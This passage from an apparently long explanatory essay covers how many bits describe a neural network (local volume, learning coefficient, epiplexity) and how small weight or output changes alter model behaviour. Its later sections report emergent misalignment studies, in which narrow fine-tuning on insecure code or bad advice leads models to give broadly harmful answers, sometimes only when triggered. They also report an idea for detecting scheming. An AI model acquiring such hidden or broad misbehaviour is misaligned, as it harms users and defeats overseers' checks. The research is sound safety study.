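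Quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few allowed values, saves more. With 16 allowed values, a weight takes 4 bits instead of, say, 16. Rounding changes the network, so the size of the smaller file is an upper bound on the description length of the rounded network, which performs about as well, but not on that of the original.

These figures are all upper bounds, as is the one from the training code, data and seed. Nobody can expect to prove a lower bound of even a megabyte for a given network. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Chaitin's theorem that every formal system has a limit L, and that nobody can prove within the system that a particular string has a description length above L. On typical machines L is often no more than a few thousand bits, although nearly all long strings have description lengths above it.

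### The learning coefficient

How far a network can be compressed depends on how precisely its weights have to be set. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, measures this with the learning coefficient λ. Consider all the weight settings near a trained network whose loss (average error) is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, their volume V shrinks too, and apart from a logarithmic factor

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

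Singling out this region takes about -log2 V bits, so each halving of ε costs another λ bits.

If every weight matters, the loss rises with the square of the distance from the best setting. Halving ε then narrows the region by a factor of √2 in every direction. Each weight therefore takes another half a bit to specify, so λ is d/2 for a network of d weights. A weight that has no effect needs no extra bits. Neural networks have many such redundancies, which make λ smaller than d/2 and the networks easier to compress.

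Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that the length of a code for data also depends on λ. Suppose a sender transmits a suitable network and then n data points, using the network's predictions to shorten the data. The shortest known message of this kind is about λ log n longer than the message of a sender who already knew the source of the data. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights matches that source exactly.

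They then tested whether λ predicts compressibility in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from many stages of training. For each copy, they found the smallest number of allowed values per weight that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. In models of up to 6.9 billion weights, this number increased linearly with the estimated λ over a large part of training. Both increased during training, so the networks became harder to compress.

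A rise of 0.5 is a loose tolerance. If the loss is in nats, the usual unit (one nat is about 1.44 bits), this rise typically lowers the probability of the correct next word fragment by about 40%.

The coefficient measures how fast the number of bits grows with precision, so it does not bound the description length itself. It is also hard to estimate. The standard method moves the weights randomly near their trained values, with a bias towards low loss, and measures the average rise in loss. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the result depends on the method's settings and probably differs from the true value.

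### Prequential coding and epiplexity

Prequential coding describes data by predicting them while learning. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits each word fragment using -log2 p bits, where p is the probability that the network gave to that fragment. Both then train their networks on the fragment, so the two copies stay identical. At the end, the receiver has both the data and the trained network.

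Finzi and colleagues find the network's share of these bits by subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same data with the final network's predictions. On a graph of the loss during training, the difference is the area between the curve and its final level. If a network trains on a billion fragments and its loss averages 0.5 bits above the final value, its share is 500 million bits. With random data the loss never falls, so the share is zero.

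This is an estimate rather than a bound, because both figures in the subtraction are upper bounds and their difference can be too high or too low.

A newer method, requential coding, avoids the problem. A student network learns from text that a teacher network generates, and the code only has to specify which text the teacher produced. This takes few bits when the student would have produced similar text. The result is an explicit program that rebuilds the student, so its length is an upper bound on the student's description length. The prequential estimate is typically several times larger than this bound.

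Finzi and colleagues use both methods to estimate a quantity they call epiplexity. Given a dataset X and a time limit, they consider every program P that can predict the data within the limit, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log2 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and the second term is the average number of bits needed to correct its predictions. The epiplexity is |P| for the chosen program. It measures how much structure a learner with limited time can usefully extract from the data.

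The time limit makes a large difference for AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and other games by playing against itself. It used no human games, so a short program containing the rules, the learning method and a seed can output the trained weights. Their ordinary description length is therefore small, which shows that a highly capable player can have a short description even when no data are given. But the weights themselves take up megabytes, and the short program takes thousands of hours to run on specialised processors.

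A short rule can also produce data with a lot, a little or nothing for a model to learn. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates by a fixed rule. There are 256 such rules, so each takes 8 bits to specify. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random. They kept improving on rule 54 and absorbed far more information from it than from the other two.

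### Local volume

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) directly estimates the probability that random weights would form a particular trained network, which none of the measures above gives. It uses the trained network as an anchor and compares other networks with it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

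The anchor's neighbourhood consists of all weight settings reachable from it in a straight line along which the average divergence stays within a tolerance, usually 0.01 nats. The local volume is the probability that random initialisation, which sets the weights before training, lands in this neighbourhood. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability converts it to bits.

To estimate the volume, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions from the anchor and search along each for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the tolerance. With n weights, the ordinary volume of the neighbourhood is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. To estimate the probability instead, they replace r^n with an integral of the initial distribution along each line.

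This method is exact when averaged over all directions, but with a limited sample it almost always underestimates the volume. When n is 31 million, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^134,000 times as much volume. Nearly all the volume can therefore lie in directions too rare to appear in a sample.

Suppose a neighbourhood in 1,000 dimensions has a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. A random direction has components along all the axes, and the short axes limit the distance r to the neighbourhood's edge, which is nearly always about 1.4. The neighbourhood's volume equals that of a ball with radius 10, so a typical sample would underestimate the volume by about 850 orders of magnitude.

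Large overestimates of the volume are rare, since the chance of overestimating it by a factor of k or more is at most 1/k. In practice, the estimated probability is therefore a lower bound, and the number of bits is an upper bound.

Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling more often from directions in which behaviour changes slowly, then correcting for this bias. They find these directions using data that Adam, a common version of gradient descent, already stores. This raised the estimates, but they say it is still unclear how close the results are to the truth.

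### The figure for Pythia 31M

For Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, Scherlis and Belrose measured divergence on 20 passages of text. They estimate the probability of drawing the trained network at random as about

1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8)

They compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row, which corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight.

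An ordinary file with 32 bits per weight takes only about 1.0 billion bits. The two figures differ because the file uses 32 bits for every weight, whatever its value, while the code behind the local volume gives short descriptions to values that are common at initialisation and long ones to values that are rare. If initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 and training moves one of them to 0.2, the initial probability density at its new value is e^50 times lower than at the centre, which adds 72 bits. Estimates of the volume also tend to be too low, which raises the figure further.

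The local volume gives an upper bound on description length. A program can generate a long numbered list of random networks. If the neighbourhood has probability P, the first network in it should appear at around position 1/P, and writing down that position takes about -log2 P bits. But for Pythia 31M, the plain file gives a tighter bound.

| Measure | What the bits describe | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
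| File size, with or without lossless compression | The exact weights | Upper bound |
| Size after quantisation | A network with nearly the same loss | Upper bound |
| Prequential coding | The trained network's share of a joint code | Estimate only |
| Requential coding | A student trained on a teacher's output | Upper bound, on average |
| Estimated local volume | A network with nearly the same behaviour | Upper bound, almost certainly |
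| Learning coefficient | Extra bits for each halving of the tolerance | No bound on the total |

The tolerance has a fairly small effect on the description length. In Pythia 31M, the local volume grows roughly as the tolerance to the power n/2, as it would if every weight mattered. Loosening the tolerance from 0.01 to 1 nat would therefore save only about 3.3 bits per weight, leaving more than 35 bits per weight.

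### Changes during training and in overfitted networks

Local volume shrank as Pythia 31M trained, quickly at first and then smoothly, so the network's description length grew. Urdshals and colleagues likewise found that larger Pythia models became less compressible during training.

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with 3.4 million weights to a "poisoned" one, which they trained to label its training pictures correctly but do badly on another set of pictures. The poisoned network had a smaller local volume, so its behaviour took more bits to describe.

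For much of training, the poisoned network learned more slowly and had the larger volume. Its volume became the smaller one at about step 30,000, when its performance on new pictures began to diverge strongly from its performance on the pictures it was trained to get wrong.

The difference in volume also appeared when Scherlis and Belrose measured it only on ordinary training pictures, where the two networks behaved alike. They hope such measurements will eventually help detect hidden behaviour, including scheming, in which a system behaves well in training to pursue a different goal later. The poisoned network only misclassified pictures, so using the measurements to detect scheming remains untested.

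### What the figure leaves out

The Pythia figure measures how rare one network's exact behaviour is under random initialisation. Training with a different seed would produce another language model of similar quality, but its predictions would probably differ from the original network's by more than 0.01 nats on average, so it would fall outside the neighbourhood.

Even networks with identical behaviour can fall outside. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged but moves the network to a distant point in weight space. The neurons in a layer of 1,024 can be ordered in about 2^8,769 ways. That number is small compared with 2^1,200,000,000, but there could be far more networks that are equally capable and behave differently.

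If there were 2^1,199,999,990 separate neighbourhoods of that size, each containing a capable language model, one random draw in 1,024 would land in one. The real share must be much smaller, because every training run starts from a random draw and untrained networks predict text no better than chance. But untrained networks would fail this consistently whether the share was 2^-100 or 2^-1,000,000,000.

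Nor is the figure the probability that training finds this network. Scherlis and Belrose express that probability as a product:

P(training ends in A) = (initial probability of A) × (average factor by which training raises the density in A)

For Pythia 31M the first factor may be 10^-360,000,000, but the second can be almost as large as the inverse of the first. If the same seed, data and hardware always lead to the same weights, the probability of those weights given all three is 1. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. That share would be close to the probability that matters for accidents in training, but they have not measured it.

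### Simple functions are common among random networks

Many weight settings can produce the same function from inputs to outputs. If all the weights leading out of a neuron are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without affecting the result. With 100 incoming weights of 8 bits each, that frees 800 bits. A function that needs only a few neurons leaves the incoming weights of the rest free, so it should come up much more often than one that needs them all. For the same reason, a string with a short program has a high algorithmic probability.

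*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) summarises the evidence for this simplicity bias. In 2019 Valle-Pérez and colleagues found that the probabilities of different functions under random weights vary by many orders of magnitude and fall roughly exponentially with the functions' complexity. Teney and colleagues reported in 2024 that a given type of network with random weights usually produces functions of a characteristic complexity, which is often low. In 2025 Mingard and colleagues found the exponential pattern again. When they made networks behave more chaotically, the bias weakened and the networks did worse on new data.

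Simplicity bias helps explain why a random network that fits its training data might also do well on new data. If a random draw produces the correct function with probability p, drawing until a network fits takes at most about 1/p draws on average. This is like choosing from a list of 1/p rules, so an Occam bound applies with -log2 p in place of the rule's length. The number of examples needed depends on the functional information of the correct function, not on the number of weights.

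Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result of this kind for ordinary networks with continuous weights. They consider a learner that picks at random, with equal probability, from all networks of width W and depth D that fit n examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can explain the data, the learner's error rate is at most about

w · d · W · D / n

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A network 1,000 neurons wide and 10 layers deep has about 10 million weights. If a network 10 wide and 2 deep explains the data, the product is only 200,000. Nobody could carry out this kind of random selection in practice, but the theorem shows that good performance on new data doesn't always depend on gradient descent.

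### Guess and Check

The volume hypothesis holds that among all the networks that fit the training data, those that do well on new data take up most of the volume in parameter space, and that this, more than any special property of gradient descent, explains why training works. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that gradient descent arrives at functions with nearly the same probabilities as random sampling would, but Pakman and colleagues point out that the argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide layers.

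Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the hypothesis in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* with Guess and Check, a method that draws random weights until a network labels every training example correctly. They reported that the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as those trained by gradient descent. In a toy example with 11 training points, they also deliberately trained networks to fit those points and fail on five others, which showed that bad solutions exist. Ordinary training didn't produce such networks.

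*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) supports the same idea. It estimated the volume of different solutions for a small network that had to separate points on a spiral. Badly overfitted solutions existed but took up so little volume that training was unlikely to find them.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found a flaw in the comparison by Chiang and colleagues. The initial weights were so large that gradient descent almost stopped as soon as a network fitted the data. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 pictures of handwritten zeros and sevens. With the large initial weights, trained networks labelled 83.6% of new pictures correctly, close to the 82.8% for random networks. With standard initial weights, they reached 96.3%. The random networks' accuracy stayed the same, because multiplying all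 the weights in a layer by the same positive number doesn't affect which label scores highest.

Widening the networks improved the trained ones but had little effect on the random ones. Deepening them made both kinds worse. Peleg and Hein conclude that the networks that do best on new pictures occupy only a small part of the volume, and that gradient descent is itself biased toward them.

### The effect of more data

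Guess and Check works only with very little data. A random labelling of 16 pictures in two categories is right once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further picture doubles the number of tries. For 600 pictures in ten categories, random labelling would take about 10^600 tries.

Pakman and colleagues avoided drawing so many networks by using an algorithm from physics. It flips a few weights at a time and becomes less likely to move to combinations of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. It estimates how many networks have each combination from the adjustments needed to visit all combinations equally often. Some runs took about three weeks.

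The weights could only be +1 or -1. These are the results for the smallest of three network types, where "typical random network" means the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training pictures:

| Pictures of | Training pictures | Typical random network | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
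| Handwritten digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

In most cases, the gap between the two methods narrowed as the training set grew. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, who used more data and found that typical networks often matched or outperformed trained ones.

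However, whether the gap narrows depends partly on how one measures it. On digits, the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 pictures, but 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Networks trained by gradient descent still made fewer errors in every comparison with 600 pictures.

Results on network size also conflict. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of neural networks, Guess and Check gets worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper. Peleg and Hein found that width had little effect and depth was harmful, while in Pakman and colleagues' experiments wider networks usually did better. Alexander and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple answer even in simple settings.

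Trained and typical networks can also differ when their test scores are the same. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), networks that had learned a task in modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) then had to memorise noisy data. Networks sampled by volume kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with a version of Adam fell to about 75%. So even if random sampling correctly predicted a trained network's test score, it might not predict what the network does when conditions change, which is when an unwanted goal would matter.

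Nobody has run these comparisons on a network large enough to be a capable agent. The largest network that Pakman and colleagues sampled had about 152,000 weights and was trained on at most 600 pictures. A language model with 8 billion weights is about 50,000 times larger.

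## Experiments on how small a change yields a different working behaviour

A software fault or further training usually changes a network that already works, so the relevant quantity is the conditional description length of the new behaviour given that network. This can be far smaller than the roughly one billion bits estimated from local volume for even a small language model. For example, the instruction "Answer in French" has 16 characters, or 128 bits, and changes the language of every reply a multilingual model gives.

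An instruction leaves the weights alone. Researchers have also tested how small a change to the network itself can alter what it does.

### Random noise around a trained network

In the simplest of these tests, Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added a random number to every weight of a trained language model. They drew the numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero. They define the solution density as the probability that this noise raises the model's score s on a task by at least a margin m:

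δ(m) = P[ s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m ]

Here θ denotes the trained weights and ε the noise. The quantity -log2 δ(m) is a functional information, but its candidates are drawn from the neighbourhood of a trained network rather than generated by coin tosses.

The models belonged to the Qwen2.5 family and had between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Of 500 noisy copies of the smallest model, 0% did at least as well as the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest model, the shares were 64% and 60%, which each correspond to less than one bit.

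These shares are for a margin of zero. Noise that altered a few answers at random would match or beat the original about half the time, so much of the increase may only mean that larger networks tolerate noise better. But the density also rose with size when Gan and Isola required a gain of five percentage points. Across seven tasks, including programming and chemistry, noisy copies that did well on one task often did badly on another.

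The effect depends on pretraining. When Gan and Isola searched around untrained networks, success stayed near zero at every size. They found the same dependence in a small network that predicts how a curve continues. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, straight lines and other shapes, the network's noisy copies continued a line in many different ways, some of them right. Without pretraining, none of the copies continued it well. Pretraining on straight lines alone left nothing to improve, because the network already predicted them almost perfectly.

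### What the selection costs in bits

Gan and Isola used the noise as a training method. They made 5,000 noisy copies of a model, tested each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and answered each new question by a vote among them. This raised the GSM8K score of a model with 3 billion weights from 79.8% to 87.1%. In most settings, the method matched or beat standard training methods that used the same amount of computation. The single best copy also did better than the original model, but by much less than the vote of 50.

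Part of the gain came from the format of the answers, since a strict checker rejects a correct number that does not follow the required marker. In a run that reached 86.7%, the original model had solved 19.0% of the questions but written the answer in the wrong format. It had got another 12.3% wrong that the vote got right. By these figures, the original would have passed the strict check on only about 56% of the questions, far below the 79.8% reported for the same model elsewhere in the paper. The size of the gain depends heavily on how one marks the answers.

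The noise consists of 3 billion random numbers, but a computer can generate them all from a single seed. Given the model and the generator, specifying one of 5,000 seeds takes log2 5,000, or about 12, bits. Specifying 50 of them takes at most about 615 bits, or about 400 if their order doesn't matter. The model takes up 48 billion bits at 16 bits per weight.

Someone who applied this noise at random would have at least a one in 5,000 chance of choosing the best copy on the list. That rate may not hold for real accidents, because a damaged file or a programming error does not add Gaussian noise to every weight.

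### Noise on the outputs alone

Gan and Isola concluded that dense clusters of specialised networks surround the trained weights of a large model. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains but found that they don't require changing the weights.

A language model scores every word fragment in its vocabulary before picking the next one. Dufour and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a random number to each score. Each set of random numbers replaced one noisy copy and favoured the same fragments on every question. The selection and the vote worked as before.

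This raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights, from 63.3% to 81.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Adding noise to all the weights, with the same number of candidates, raised it to 74.7%. In a larger comparison of 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods did not differ significantly in 22, and each was significantly better in three.

Other tests also suggest that the location of the noise hardly matters. On Countdown, noise in a single component of the network's first block produced at least 85% of the full gain. Dufour and colleagues explain that a small change anywhere in the network shifts the output scores. When weight noise changed the model's preferred next token, a linear estimate of these shifts predicted the same change about 90% of the time.

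Strong models often did not need the selection step either. OLMo reached 77.7% on MATH-500 with ordinary random sampling and a vote over many answers to each question. Selection did help weaker models. On Countdown, a model with 1.5 billion weights reached 37.4% with selected noisy copies, but at most 34.3% with ordinary sampling and a vote.

Despite this challenge, the change still takes few bits to specify, because a seed of about 12 bits also specifies a set of output biases. Where ordinary sampling is enough, even fewer bits are needed, since a vote requires no information about the task beyond a way to compare answers. The model could already solve the extra problems some of the time, and voting made it more reliable.

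A well-pretrained network is also still needed, but the gains are no longer good evidence for a dense cluster of experts in weight space. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out such clusters. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion.

### Random search for a chosen behaviour

A higher score on maths problems is a loose target. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) also searched for behaviours they had specified in advance.

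Researchers started with GSM8K and 18 language models from seven families. They made 300 copies of each model with different amounts of noise, kept the 20 that scored highest, and counted a copy as an expert if it still beat the original on new examples. They found experts for 12 of the 18 models. On average, a fifth of the kept copies were experts.

They then ran the same search for nine specific behaviours, such as answering in a given language, adopting a persona, copying the input, or applying a letter cipher. To see why some were easier to find, they trained each model to show each behaviour and measured how far they could alter the trained change before it lost half its effect. Random search found no experts in the quarter of cases that tolerated the least alteration, and succeeded in only 17% of cases in the quarter that tolerated the most.

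Random noise therefore produces small improvements in something a model already attempts much more easily than it produces one particular behaviour. A search of 300 copies is also small, and is likely to find only changes with a probability of about 1 in 300 (eight bits) or higher. But any unwanted behaviour would count as an accident, so the probability of an accident depends on the combined probability of all of them, which the nine searches do not measure.

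### Training 13 numbers

Training can find small changes that random search would miss. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, prepared a set of fixed random patterns and let training adjust only the strength of each. They changed a weight matrix W to

W' = W + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + ... + v_u P_u)V^T

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W and capture the directions in which W acts most strongly. The matrices P are random and fixed, and training changes only the numbers v. Because many weight matrices can share the same v, a whole model can have as few as one adjustable number.

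Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and earns a reward if its final answer is right. Training 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Training a single number raised it by about four points.

The size of this gain is uncertain, because other results in the same paper put the model's baseline at 88.2% and its final score at 91.8%. Harder problems provide better evidence. Across six maths tests, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed only 13 numbers, and to 55.2% when it could change every weight. The small update thus gave about two-thirds of the full gain, although the baseline and the full-training score come from a different study.

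The 13 numbers have 2^208 possible settings, or about 4 × 10^62. Nobody has measured what share of them work, so 208 bits is an upper bound on the description length of the change and is of little help in estimating its probability under random draws. If only one setting worked, even 10^50 random draws would almost certainly miss it.

Training avoided this search by using feedback. The model attempted each of 7,500 problems four times in each of three passes, producing 90,000 graded answers, each of which supplied at most one bit. Reinforcement learning used these grades to set the direction in which all 13 numbers moved. Morris and colleagues also tried several step sizes and kept the best. A change that can be recorded in 200 bits can therefore take far more information and computation to find.

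When the model learned by imitating written solutions rather than by receiving rewards, training 13 numbers brought it only to 83%. A reward depends only on whether the answer is right, but Morris and colleagues suggest that a written solution contains many details irrelevant to getting the answer right, which the network has to store along with the useful parts.

The Occam bound for learned rules implies that such a small change limits overfitting. If the pretrained network is independent of the 7,500 training problems, only the 208 bits of the change count towards the description length in the bound. With 95% confidence, the error rate on new problems of the same kind is then at most about 10 percentage points above the error rate in training.

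That independence is doubtful for Qwen, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Meta's Llama models needed about ten times as many adjustable numbers to do equally well. Larger models within a family needed fewer. Morris and colleagues, who tested only maths, suggest that the knowledge was already in the network and that training changed only its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

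### One fixed push for every input

Gröger and colleagues tested a similar idea on other subjects. They trained one list of numbers for each layer of a network and added it to that layer's output. Each list was the same for every input, so any difference between the answers to two questions had to come from the original network.

Across 17 tasks and 18 models, these fixed additions raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a standard fine-tuning method, reached 74.5%. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product it adds to a weight matrix. The adapter's rank, which is the number of columns in the first thin matrix and of rows in the second, was eight in this comparison.

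For a network of 1.5 billion weights, the fixed additions contain about 40,000 numbers and the LoRA adapters contain 9.2 million. The table gives the sizes of these and the earlier changes in bits, assuming 16 bits for each trained number.

| Change to a trained model | Bits needed, at most | How researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| One of 5,000 noisy copies | 12 | Testing every copy |
| 50 of 5,000 noisy copies | 400 | Testing every copy |
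| 13 trained numbers | 208 | Reinforcement learning |
| One fixed addition per layer | 640,000 | Training on examples |
| Rank-8 LoRA adapters | 147 million | Training on examples |

All these figures exclude the description length of the original network, the random number generator and the code that applies the change. The last two figures are probably far too high, because nobody looked for the shortest description of the trained numbers.

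### Emergent misalignment

All these changes were meant to make a model do what its developers wanted. In emergent misalignment, a limited change makes a model worse in many ways that nobody trained. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly.

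Later studies reproduced the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports it for both insecure code and incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Incorrect advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtly incorrect advice caused slightly more than obviously incorrect advice.

The rate of misaligned answers varies widely. Researchers usually measure it by having another language model grade the answers. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

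*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that 6.6% of coherent answers were misaligned for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, fine-tuned on insecure code. With a sample of 400 answers, the uncertainty range is 4.3% to 10.1%, which includes the 4.7% that Betley and colleagues found for the same model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports higher rates for models trained on bad advice. On questions outside the subject of their training, 26.8% of answers were misaligned after medical advice, 27.3% after sports advice and 34.5% after financial advice.

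Fine-tuning of any kind might weaken a model's good behaviour, so testing the effect of insecure code requires a control. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes experiments that fine-tuned open models with 4 to 671 billion weights on either insecure code or, as the control, secure code. Each experiment used two random seeds, and a rise in misalignment counted as consistent only if it was significant with both. The paper also reports replicating the effect in GPT-4o, where misalignment rose by 13.4 percentage points on a general test and by 23.1 on a test of deception. But it cites a study that found no effect from insecure code in another Qwen model of 32 billion weights.

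### How little it takes to cause it

The training data for these experiments contain millions of bits, but choosing between good and bad data can take very few. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers generated a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to every question. Once all three sets exist, fewer than two bits determine which one the training script reads. Someone could select bad data by entering the wrong file name or by failing to notice subtle errors in a dataset that looks normal. Fine-tuning on that data then changes the model's behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, one such run took between 20 and 75 minutes on a single processor.

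The resulting change to the network can also be small. According to *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026), Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that rank-1 adapters are enough to cause emergent misalignment. A 5,000 by 5,000 weight matrix has 25 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter for it has 10,000, or 160,000 bits at 16 bits each.

The smallest adapters had a weaker effect on another measure in the same paper, the model's bias towards harmless tasks when it predicts the outcome of a coin flip in the user's part of a conversation. None of the fine-tuning examples resembled this situation. In a model with 14 billion weights, rank-1 adapters trained on sports and financial advice left about half of the bias in place, while rank-32 adapters removed far more of it.

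*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding a vector to a network's activations can cause emergent misalignment without changing the weights. A moderate steering strength had the greatest effect, and adding the vector in two of the higher layers of one model had almost none.

The original network seems to partly determine where the misalignment appears. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal signals that each test question produced before any narrow fine-tuning. From these signals they could predict how well aligned the answers would be after fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out tendencies the network already had, but does not prove it.

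### Limits of the evidence on misalignment

Superficial features of the examples affect how easily a model switches between misaligned and aligned behaviour. In the experiments of *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this rapid recovery turned out to depend on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths without changing the meaning, the models could still go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery, but less abruptly.

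A model that passes the usual test may still be misaligned in other situations. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide the problem until something in the context brings it back. Versions of GPT-4o trained on mixtures that included insecure code gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions more often when the prompt contained a code template. The rates also varied greatly between questions.

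Even at the highest rate above, 34.5%, about two-thirds of the answers were not misaligned. Emergent misalignment is broad, but giving harmful answers to some questions some of the time falls well short of coherently pursuing one outcome.

### What the network has to contain already

Small changes work only after pretraining has built the necessary abilities. Gröger and colleagues tested whether OLMo-2-7B, at different points in its pretraining, could learn to write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. After 9 billion word fragments of pretraining, the model learned only 7 or 8 of the scripts with one fixed addition per layer, but at least 40 with LoRA, a larger change. After 105 billion fragments, it learned 38 to 41 with the fixed additions.

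When a task needs information that pretraining did not supply, the model has to get it elsewhere. When Gröger and colleagues reduced trained LoRA adapters to the part that was the same for every input, the models kept 92% of their gain on rules such as copying the input, but only 74% on a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words. A random reordering of the alphabet takes about 88 bits to specify, and a network cannot already contain a newly invented one.

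The total size of a program is therefore a poor guide to the chance of an accidental switch. A model with 7 billion weights fills about 10^11 bits, but an accident that starts from that model only has to produce the difference between it and a model with the new behaviour. The probability of this depends on how many changes would produce the new behaviour and on which changes faults and training tend to make. Training may routinely produce a 200-bit difference that random noise would almost never produce.

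These experiments don't show that an equally small change can give a model a new goal. A model that writes its answer after the right marker, or solves more problems because 50 copies vote, has not begun to pursue a goal. A higher score may not even reflect greater skill. In one chemistry test by Dufour and colleagues, noise and selection raised a small model's accuracy to 24.9%, largely because it gave the most common answer to 76% of the questions. Giving that answer to every question would have scored 31.9%.

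A network that can already plan and carry out long tasks would be different, because it has the machinery for pursuing a goal. Changing the goal might take only the bits that specify the new one, as with the mistyped sign in a planning program. But maths scores and harmful answers to single questions cannot establish whether a trained network stores its goals in a form that such a small change could redirect.

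## Observations of whether real failures are coherent

The way a system fails may give some evidence of whether it pursues a goal. A system with an unwanted goal should fail in much the same way each time, while one that has malfunctioned or lost track of its task should fail differently from one run to the next.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to measure how language models fail. They generally ran a model on the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

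error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error the error-incoherence. A value of 0 means every error is the same, and 1 means the errors follow no consistent pattern.

They calculated this share in more than one way, with similar results. The simplest version, the Brier score, writes each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other, then adds up the squared differences from the right list. For a question with four options, it works out as follows:

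| Answers over many runs | Average error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 0% |
| Always wrong, spread evenly over the three wrong options | 2 | 33% |
| Right half the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 1 | 50% |
| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always the same wrong option | 0.02 | 99% |

In the last row, the errors are all identical, yet the error-incoherence is 99%. This is because the measure compares each error with the model's average behaviour, which includes its right answers, and not with its other errors. A system that did the same harmful thing in one of every hundred runs would also score 99%.

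### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The main experiments used three models from 2025 (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion weights. Two of the tests were multiple-choice, GPQA on difficult science questions and MMLU on general knowledge. In a third, SWE-bench, models repair real software and automatic tests check the result. In a fourth, models answer questions such as whether they would accept changes to their training objectives.

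When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how much the models wrote while reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length. It also rose with the number of actions the models took in software repair.

Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain this result. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each GPQA question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found the same pattern when they split the software repairs by number of actions.

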